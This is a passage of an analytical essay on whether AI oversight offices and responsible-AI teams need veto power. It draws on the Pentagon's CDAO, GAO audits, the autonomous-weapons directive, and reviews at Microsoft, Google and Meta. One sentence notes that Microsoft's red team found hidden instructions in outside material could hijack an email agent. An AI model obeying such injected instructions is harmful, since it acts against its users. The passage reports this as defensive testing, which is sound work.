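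A final objection is that the theory fits opposite outcomes, so it can't explain why leaders ignore one office and give another a veto. Critics can call the first office a façade and the second a more convincing façade. Barnes and Burke, in *The Diffusion of Rights*, also found that practices varied too much to be classed simply as symbolic or substantive. They studied how six organizations responded to the duty under American law to accommodate people with disabilities. Each organization's practices depended on its own characteristics and on how it had encountered the law.

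### How to tell appearance from weak powers

Programs may behave the same way under this view and the weak-powers view, so leaders' response to a bypass is more useful evidence. If leaders wanted real oversight but designed it badly, they would probably repair it, for example by restoring a reviewer's lost powers or disciplining the manager who went around the review. If they wanted only the appearance of oversight, they would probably do nothing unless the bypass became public.

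The example below uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds between the two views. The updated chance that the office exists for appearance is then the probability of the observation under that view, divided by the sum of the observation's probabilities under both views.

| Observation | Probability if for appearance | Probability if merely weak | Updated chance that it is for appearance |
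|---|---|---|---|
| The office has no veto | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Leaders strengthen it after a bypass makes the news | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| Leaders strengthen it after learning of a bypass privately | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Leaders do nothing after learning of a bypass privately | 90% | 40% | 69% |

An observer can't judge from the lack of a veto whether an office exists for appearance, and can infer little from a reform after a scandal. NASA's weak safety office after Challenger could have been a gesture to the public or an honest reform that didn't go far enough. The Navy's 1985 repairs to SUBSAFE are better evidence of sincerity, because no new disaster had forced them. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office don't fit the appearance view well either, because a leader who wanted that office for show would be unlikely to cut its staff by public order.

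Inaction is harder to interpret, because sincere leaders under competitive pressure may also do nothing. Easy fixes help to distinguish them from leaders who want the office only for appearance. Counting how many releases skipped review delays no launch, so competition does little to explain a failure to count them. Meyer and Rowan would expect a decoupled organization to avoid collecting such figures. If leaders refuse to count bypasses, or receive the count and never ask about it, the appearance view becomes more plausible.

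Outsiders rarely see how leaders respond to a bypass that never became public. Much of what they know comes from people who resigned in protest, as Leike did. These accounts can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of how often leaders listen, because employees whose objections succeeded have less reason to leave or to speak publicly.

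## Did slowness or weak powers cost the Pentagon's AI office its influence?

Outsiders seldom learn how leaders treat a reviewer in private, but two government watchdogs spent years examining the Pentagon's AI office, and their published reports give a partial view. The watchdogs describe an office with a broad mission and few ways to make anyone follow its guidance. Their reports contain little about slow reviews, since the office mostly wrote guidance and left programs to apply it.

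### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The office began as a builder of AI. In June 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under its chief information officer, who is responsible for the department's computer systems. The center's job was to move AI from development into military use, starting with projects such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need repair. It also had to coordinate every department AI project costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

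In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the JAIC to merge with three other data and software organizations to form the CDAO. The new office started work in February 2022 and reported directly to her. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" office. The CDAO had authority over policy, research and buying, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* points out.

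A February 2022 memo gave the CDAO four jobs: leading AI strategy and policy, breaking down barriers to adoption, providing digital infrastructure, and spreading proven tools across the department. Approving or rejecting a program's AI was not one of them. The CDAO was therefore closer to a service provider than a gatekeeper from the start, and its leaders were already responsible for removing barriers four years before Hegseth's AI strategy.

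On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent reports that the office's programs continue and that the new term does not change existing AI regulation. But the office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven, the targeting software the office manages.

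### Two readings of the 2025 move

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the JAIC, was the critic in the first section who saw the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. He told Breaking Defense that the change would have made more sense once AI was well established in the military. He also noted that Feinberg's memo left out the office's links with the combatant commands, which run military operations and had tested its tools in the field. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, agreed that the move was risky and said its success would depend on whether AI had already "achieved escape velocity within the services".

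The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, is a precedent for their concern. It once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

Mapes disagrees, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work "much more quickly" and concentrate on delivering AI to the rest of the department. For example, he says, the office no longer has to maintain its own business office. When Feinberg announced the move, a defense official also promised that it would not add layers of review.

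Both men have a stake, since Shanahan built the office's predecessor and Mapes helps run the office. Neither gave figures, and later events don't show which of them is right. The military's use of Maven surged in 2026, largely because of an order from Feinberg, but the department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

Shanahan and Mapes are arguing about how fast the military will adopt AI. Neither addresses whether the office can check a system that a program wants to use. Mapes could be right about delivery even if the office has become a weaker reviewer. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy strengthened the CDAO's claim on other units' data, which helps it supply AI, but the office now answers to an official whose job is to speed up adoption.

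### Two years without a charter

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, evaluated the CDAO from January 2023 to June 2024. The office should have had a charter setting out its duties and its authority over others by June 1, 2022, but the charter was still a draft two years later, according to the inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials blamed the amount of coordination the charter required across the department and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policies.

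The inspector general found more than 60 directives, memos and other documents still in force that belonged to the four organizations merged into the CDAO. The new drafts would have canceled or absorbed only six.

The CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about their responsibilities. Hicks had told the CDAO to create "enabling digital infrastructure", while the chief information officer was responsible for information systems. The two offices could not agree on what "digital infrastructure" meant, particularly for the cloud systems that run AI, and both worried that their duties overlapped. They did cooperate on some things, such as a shared database of AI spending. Still, a program manager who disliked one office's answer might have tried the other, although the inspector general does not report that anyone did.

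John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendations. He argued that the CDAO already had explicit authority to carry out the department's 2023 AI strategy because the deputy secretary had signed it, and that the office was following written guidance for doing so. GAO confirms that the CDAO shared such guidance in March 2024. Turner conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but denied that missing paperwork was the reason. He wanted the report to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure" for uneven use of AI. The inspector general refused because the evaluation had gathered no evidence on that point.

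Turner's reply has some force. People from 44 defense organizations attended the CDAO's working group on the strategy in the spring of 2024, which suggests that much of the department was willing to deal with an office that had no charter. But sending someone to a meeting is easy, and a charter would matter more when a military service refused a request from the office, because the office could then cite a rule that bound them both.

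The department took too long to define the CDAO's powers, which left the office weak. Hegseth complains about a different kind of slowness, and the inspector general describes no program waiting for the CDAO to finish a review. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary for about 42 months, and for at least 28 of them it had no approved charter. Direct access to the Pentagon's second-ranking official was evidently not enough to get one written on time, which suggests that Shanahan's argument about the reporting line explains only part of the office's trouble. By August 2025 the charter was in force, and Feinberg gave Michael three months to recommend changes to it.

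### The voluntary toolkit

The CDAO's main instrument for checking individual systems is the Responsible AI Toolkit. It helps a project team identify and track where its system falls short of the department's AI ethics principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The CDAO describes this as "a voluntary process", in a passage that the DoD Inspector General quotes in a footnote.

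A program that ignores the toolkit breaks no rule, so this does not count as routing around the office. The expected penalty, qF, in the first section's inequality is therefore zero. A program will use the toolkit only if the help is worth the time it takes and the changes it leads to.

Some teams may be unable to use responsible AI tools even if they want to. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the tools were not available in the classified environment, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings by the AI news site Bot Mutiny. An Air Force respondent said that contractors disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A team that had bought such a model could lack the information needed to complete an assessment.

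In another GAO review, officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their own policies did not require it. This is one example from a different activity, but it suggests that telling programs about a good practice often isn't enough to make them adopt it.

### What GAO found in ten components

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI policy. The auditors surveyed ten Pentagon components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that work on intelligence or on countering weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which performs tasks with some independence.

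The auditors compared the answers with six "tenets", such as governance, from a 2021 memo. The tenets are meant to put the department's ethics principles into practice. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* and Bot Mutiny report the results.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the system that matched the tenets | Four said there were none |
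| An oversight body established in guidance, or steps toward one | Nine |
| Oversight activities established in guidance, or steps toward them | Seven |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks identified by the respondent's office | Six had identified some, four had not |

At least two components had an oversight body, or plans for one, but had taken no steps to assign it any work. This may be what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, though a component that was still setting up its body would have given the same answers.

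GAO warns that the results do not represent the whole department. Even if the ten uses had been a random sample, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Respondents may also have overlooked similar requirements that went by another name. Still, the survey shows that a system could be far enough along for GAO to ask about it while its own office knew of no requirement tied to the policy.

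The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, the day Feinberg moved the CDAO. GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026, but the survey answers date from when the office still reported to the deputy secretary, so the move can hardly explain the gaps respondents described.

The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for working-level staff on responsible AI since 2021, held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The office's loss of its direct line to the deputy secretary can't explain the gap, because it happened in the same month that the council began meeting again. GAO had started its audit in September 2024, and the auditors' questions may have encouraged the restart. The council still has no charter that says who does what or how often it should meet, and GAO thinks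 it could lapse again.

The move may have done more harm to staffing. A 2023 memo authorized ten people for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but the division had only three in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven posts while the office was restructuring after the move. A staff count from just before August 2025 would show how much of the shortage already existed.

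The department was also slow to carry out its responsible AI plan. The plan, published in 2022, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices across the department. In April 2026, 29 were still unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own goals of completing 56 percent by the end of September 2024, 76 percent a year later and 84 percent by the end of September 2026. The 35 finished lines were just under 55 percent of the total, one line short of the 2024 goal. To meet the 2026 goal, the department would have had to finish 19 more in about five months, after taking nearly four years to finish the first 35.

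The number of completed tasks is a poor measure of oversight. One of the first tasks that components completed was naming or hiring people to lead their responsible AI work, which is useful but doesn't show whether their systems are reliable. GAO found that the CDAO tracked which tasks were complete but had no measure of how well responsible AI was being put into practice.

### 378 uses of AI and three people

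In February 2026, CDAO officials counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department and said the real number was probably higher. That is 126 uses for each of the three people in the Responsible AI Division, or about 38 for each of the ten it was supposed to have. The division writes guidance and does not review every use, so these figures are not caseloads.

These numbers do give an idea of how much work mandatory central review would take. If each review took one person a month, three people would need ten and a half years to review the 378 uses, and ten people would need just over three years. Programs would be adding new uses in the meantime. If the department gave the division a veto without hiring anyone, programs that can now ignore the office would wait years for its approval. Risk tiers would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to assign each use to a tier.

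A shortage of trained people also makes hiring harder. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department replied in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later, it had given GAO no further information.

### Decentralized by design

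Much of what could look like programs avoiding the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, is official policy. The 2022 plan gives the CDAO a central role in writing guidance and assigns execution to components, an arrangement officials described to GAO as "federated". The 2023 AI strategy likewise directs components to carry it out according to their own missions and their own assessment of how advanced they are.

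So the Air Force was doing what the plan asked when it built its own structure for governing AI. Its officials told GAO that, while the council wasn't meeting, they had trouble learning what other components were doing. Joint Staff officials, who support the country's most senior military officer, had trouble coordinating their part of the 2022 plan. Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components in all described problems that would have "benefited from collaboration". These officials wanted help from the center and could not get it, which is nearly the opposite of routing around an office.

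The services are also building their own AI software. In March 2026 Feinberg made Maven an official long-term program and, in effect, the department's main system for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. Yet the Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army is developing Next Generation Command and Control even though it has a Maven contract. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes this as the kind of fragmentation that a common system should have ended.

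Duplicating Maven may waste money, but it isn't the same as avoiding review. CSIS cites no rule that required the services to use only Maven, and a service that builds its own software must still test it. The services may need something else, because Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting and they also want software that can direct thousands of drones. Some units bought AI on their own because they had no central guidance to follow. FEDweek, a news outlet for federal employees, reported an earlier GAO finding that many parts of the department were acquiring AI although it had issued no department-wide guidance on doing so.

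The 2022 plan openly delegated this work, but the CDAO has little ability to supervise it. The office lacks a full count of the department's AI uses, and neither watchdog describes a procedure for the office to take over a component's decision. The office would have difficulty telling a component that neglected its duties from one that performed them well.

### The mandatory review of autonomous weapons

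The Pentagon is stricter about autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before development and again before deployment, according to a summary by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program.

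The 2023 revision added a working group to prepare these decisions. It includes the CDAO, the operational testing office DOT&E, the Joint Staff, the general counsel and several policy and acquisition offices, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The group advises the military services on whether a weapon needs senior approval and collects information for the reviewers. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that senior officials "are ultimately making the call". So the CDAO has no power to stop a weapon alone, though it takes part in a review that can.

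Programs can start work without any review. Horowitz said the directive did not cover laboratory research, early prototypes or field experiments, according to *DOD on killer AI robots*, an article on the military news site SOFREP. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often the review happens. In 2019, seven years after the directive appeared, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet concluded that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The outlet asked again, but the Pentagon had not answered by the time the revised directive came out in 2023.

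An approval requirement may influence what programs build even when no review takes place. Some Pentagon leaders treated the 2012 directive as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to autonomous systems, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They may have avoided proposing such weapons because they expected a refusal or a long fight. If so, the directive prevented some dangerous projects and probably some useful ones, without anyone examining either kind. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made approval easier by clarifying how to get it. This agrees with DORA's finding that software teams did better when they understood the approval process.

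Programs can also design a weapon to stay outside the category. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and complete a mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a human operator still decides whether to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses the Altius to show that a weapon's classification can depend on how people operate it as well as on its capabilities. Keeping an operator in charge is a sensible response to the rule because it reduces the danger. But a commander could later bring the weapon under the directive by changing the operating procedure, and because the hardware would stay the same, someone would have to notice the change in procedure.

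The definition is also unclear in places. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If they may, a weapon that chooses its own targets in practice could avoid the senior review. CSIS also points out that officials still apply the definition to drones and missiles, although the software that directs them may soon select the targets.

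On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would write the existing review into law and set standards for testing. The bill would also require the department to keep records of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. A law would make the review harder to abolish, but the Senate's bill relies on DOT&E for testing, and the Pentagon proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

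The directive gives reviewers far more formal authority than the CDAO has over other AI. Testing whether strong powers prevent avoidance by comparing the two would require results from both. The only public figure for the weapons review is a zero from 2019, which could mean that the rule worked perfectly or that programs always found a way around it.

### Which explanation fits the CDAO

Weak powers explain the CDAO's trouble as an overseer better than slow review does. The office had no charter for more than two years. Its toolkit was voluntary, and components were responsible for applying its guidance. Four of the ten components that GAO surveyed did not know of any requirement for their system that matched the policy. Neither watchdog reports a program that avoided the CDAO because a review took too long. The long waits that Kane and Chaudhry describe were for cybersecurity approval.

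Even so, it would be misleading to say that the office lost influence because its powers were weak, since it never had much control over individual programs. It did have access to the deputy secretary, which it lost in 2025, and help to offer. The lack of help may matter as much as the lack of powers. With seven of ten posts empty and the council not meeting for months, the office had little to offer components that wanted advice, and a veto would not have changed that.

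The view that the office exists for appearance is harder to assess. Leaders authorized ten posts and left most empty, which is consistent with that view. But Hegseth has openly put speed first, and his strategy says responsible AI means using models free of restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. In response to GAO, the department agreed by email to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs. Writing a charter takes little money and delays no program, so if the council still lacks one in late 2027, the most likely reason will be lack of interest.

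Records that the Pentagon could collect, and may partly hold already, would help to separate slow review from weak powers.

| Record | Expected if slow review is the main cause | Expected if weak powers are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the toolkit in each component | Highest where assessments are quickest | Highest where the component requires it |
| Dates of requests to the CDAO and its replies | Programs stop asking after long waits | Programs don't ask even when replies are quick |
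| What programs did after the CDAO raised a concern | Many made changes, if the advice came in time | Most went ahead unchanged |
| Who was responsible for the 29 unfinished lines of effort | Mostly the CDAO, with components waiting for it | Mostly components that had not acted |

GAO could start with its existing survey answers. Four of the ten respondents reported a lack of matching requirements, and the auditors could check whether those four were less likely than the other six to have identified risks or planned to monitor their systems. Ten cases are too few to prove anything, but asking the same questions about all 378 uses would be far more informative. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, exemptions and waivers each year without naming the weapons.

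## Can a responsible AI team change a product it cannot block?

Corporate responsible AI teams offer better evidence than the Pentagon's AI office on whether reviewers need a veto, because researchers have interviewed dozens of people who worked on them. These teams look for problems such as bias, privacy violations and dangerous output, and advise product teams on how to fix them. Their staff say they won real changes without a veto, but seldom won changes that would have delayed a launch.

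### What staff told researchers in 2022 and 2023

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus, which gave the researchers some view from outside ethics work. The ethics staff generally found product teams friendly to their aims but had more trouble getting anyone to act on a problem they had identified. Ali and colleagues treat this as a case of decoupling.

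Launches were the main obstacle for ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money for a release, so staff who wanted a better dataset or a fairness test often had to ask for part of the product's budget. Product teams tended to consult them after training a model, when acting on a major suggestion meant rushing to meet the deadline. A former engineer at a large company said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team was holding up a launch. Staff who joined a project during early design reported better experiences, because the product team could still change direction.

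Ethics staff also struggled to quantify their work in companies that reward employees for meeting numerical targets. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who tried fairness-testing tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody had an answer.

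Frequent reorganizations then broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on instead of formal power. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried.

One director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards. Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. If consulting the fairness team was voluntary, he broke no rule, and the team could not require him to do it.

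Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than fixing them, since a fix may require dropping a feature or taking an extra month. One scientist summed up the instructions for a major launch three months away: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

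The same scientist also described a partial success. An ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse it. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered a selling point, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

### What staff gain and lose by invoking the law

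Staff made more progress when they could present a fix as a legal requirement or a better product. According to one of Ahlawat's interviewees, a single lawyer who says a regulation requires a change can override any disagreement from executives. Other interviewees showed product teams that a fairer system could also keep more people on the platform. During elections and public scandals, companies briefly let ethics staff change products more freely, and one engineer turned an emergency measure into a lasting project.

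Both arguments limit what staff can ask for. One interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team turned to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the business rather than its users. An engineer who wanted to improve local civic content met resistance because the content reached too few users to affect the product team's main targets. One product manager said that if a fairness fix carried no near-term legal risk and hurt the product's results, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road". Ahlawat and colleagues call the work that remains "minimum viable ethics".

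An invented example shows why these arguments work and what they leave out. A change would improve a product by 30 but cost its team 100 in delay. The team estimates a 5 percent chance of a legal loss of 1,000 if it releases the product without the change, so the change also saves it an expected 50.

| Situation | Gain to the product | Expected legal loss avoided | Cost of the change | Does the team make it? |
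|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only describes the harm | 30 | 50 | 100 | No |
| Reviewer shows that a new law doubles the legal risk | 30 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Reviewer shows that users would like the change more than expected | 60 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Reviewer suggests the change early in design | 30 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| No law applies, and the reviewer arrives late | 30 | 0 | 100 | No |

As in the first section's inequality, harm to outsiders affects the team's decision only if it also hurts the team, here through a lawsuit or lost customers. A reviewer without a veto can correct a team's beliefs about its own interests or make a fix easier, but she has much less influence when only outsiders will bear the harm.

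A responsible AI worker's influence also lasts only as long as her job. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs before the study began or lost them afterward. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described similar cuts in March 2023, as the big companies raced to release AI products.

### What makes a review board work

Some organizations assign AI oversight to a committee. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, nonprofits and universities. Eight of them worked in organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of the eight boards, all in health care or finance, could stop a system. The only technology company board,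 the only government board and one of the health boards could not.

Eight boards are too few to show that technology companies avoid giving their boards power. If three of the eight had been picked at random to be powerless, the technology and government boards would both have been picked about 11 percent of the time. But the pattern fits what interviewees said about banks and hospitals, where staff already expect someone to check their work.

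Ten of the 17 respondents said that integration with checks the organization already had, such as security review or a bank's risk management, helps internal oversight succeed. Six named support from leaders, six named developers open to oversight, and six named an existing culture of regulation. Thirteen described tension between oversight and profits as a difficulty. Six mentioned trouble holding people responsible, a problem Hadley and colleagues found especially where the board couldn't stop a system.

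A board with the power to refuse can still act quickly. One finance interviewee said low-risk systems could get approval almost instantly and complex ones within two weeks to a month. In health care, however, full approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records.

Nobody had a convincing way to tell whether a board was working. Some counted reviews or approvals, and one finance board measured success by the absence of public failures. Hadley and colleagues consider review boards among the more effective forms of internal oversight, but they rely on the opinions of 17 people and did not compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones.

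The other two studies also did not check interviewees' accounts against product records. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk, which would make these teams look weaker than they were. Staff may also have missed some of their own successes, since many of Ahlawat's interviewees said they had little insight into how product teams made final decisions.

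### What studies from 2025 and 2026 changed

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. The earlier studies often describe a few volunteers who improvised tests for bias after something had gone wrong. More recent ones describe dedicated jobs, routine tests and teams that consider bias while still defining the problem a model should solve. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance goals.

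Responsible AI teams still lack power and resources. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In studies from 2024 and 2025, staff reported having time only for superficial checks. Many interviewees across the literature feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

Deng and colleagues also confirm that regulation leads companies to invest in this work, and they add customer demand as a second source of pressure. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Companies respond faster to a customer's request than to a general promise that responsible products pay off in the long run, because a sale may depend on the request.

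The figure of 120 measures how often researchers come across the problem, not how many companies have it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though its conclusions are unflattering to the industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the underlying studies, and only two ran controlled experiments, so even this large literature provides little evidence about the effects reviewers have.

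*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on observations of three governance meetings and eight project meetings at a technology organization in 2023. The researchers had planned to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audits, but they found that developers' resistance to using them at all was the more urgent problem. The study covers only one organization, but it counts against the idea that reviewers can win over every program by offering better tools, because a developer who believes that the rules don't apply to her model has no reason to try the tools.

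### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

According to its statement to the OECD, Microsoft requires employees to notify its Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", so developers can't always choose whether to consult the reviewers. The category covers systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Besides overseeing the review, the office controls some of the rules, because it defines "restricted uses" that are subject to specific limits.

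Microsoft reports that the office has received more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019. About 450 came in the year to June 2026, roughly double the previous yearly average. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30 percent involved systems built for a particular customer. Separately, the company reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

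These numbers show only how much work came in. Microsoft's descriptions of individual cases are more informative. One case is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars inside a customer's office software. The sensitive-uses team worked with the company's red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses, to identify the main risks. These included hidden instructions in outside material that could hijack the agent.

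The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork asks users to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they have already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate an employee's performance. Microsoft offered the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, went through the same kind of review. The office and the product team worried that people would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain, so the product team designed the system to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to a selected group of American adults.

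Microsoft published these cases as examples of good practice, and it is hard to tell what the reviewers added. Few customers would want an agent that sends email without asking, so the product team might have required approval anyway. The refusal to rate employees is better evidence of the reviewers' influence, because some employers would probably have liked ratings. A record of the design before the review would show whether the product team had planned to offer them.

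Microsoft also said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the sensitive-uses team's work as "hands-on counseling", which sounds more like advice than a veto.

The team gets involved before release, and Microsoft says it is bringing responsible AI experts into development earlier. In 2025, the office started a program that gives developers guidance on new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before a formal policy exists. A dispute would presumably go to the company's executive council on responsible AI, but Microsoft gives no example of the council settling a disagreement over a product.

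### The Bard risk assessment

Google's reviewers had less influence over Bard, the chatbot the company released to compete with ChatGPT. In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended in a risk assessment that the company block the release because they believed Bard made false or dangerous statements and had inadequate safeguards. The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that Jen Gennai, who directed the group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

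Gennai gave a different account in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the analysis to a committee of senior leaders from product, research and business. The committee decided a limited, experimental launch was appropriate. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead.

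The two accounts conflict over whether Gennai made the risks look smaller. They conflict less over the recommendation, since a director who thought reviewers shouldn't make one would have had a reason to remove it. If she removed it, the committee could have read a complete list of risks without learning that the people who wrote it thought the product wasn't ready.

The reviewers controlled only a written assessment. They delivered it in the month of the launch, and both their director and the committee could overrule them. Google called Bard an "experiment" and said it had released the chatbot "with significant caution and limits". Google may have added those limits in response to the reviewers, but it might also have planned them before the assessment, so they are weak evidence of the reviewers' influence.

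Google's leaders almost certainly knew about employees' doubts. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Insurance Journal, reported that in February nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, according to 9to5Google.

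Competition seems to have weakened reviewers at Microsoft too. Ten months before the Bard assessment, ethicists and other employees had warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot anyway in February 2023, about six weeks before Google released Bard, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Microsoft already had a formal review process, its sensitive-uses program, which was more than three years old. Such a process doesn't guarantee that warnings will stop a product that leaders are in a hurry to release.

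### Meta's automated risk review

At Meta, unlike at Google, product teams once needed reviewers' approval before sending an update to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta began to replace most of these reviews with an automated system in 2025 and planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

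Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or whose teams want more advice, but in most cases the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

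Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the change would simplify decisions and was "empowering product teams". Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, while human experts would still handle new and complex issues. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

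The argument for the change, as for risk tiers, is that simple cases shouldn't wait behind difficult ones. Katie Harbath, a former public policy official at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked the results. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about who would judge the risks. He said that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks.

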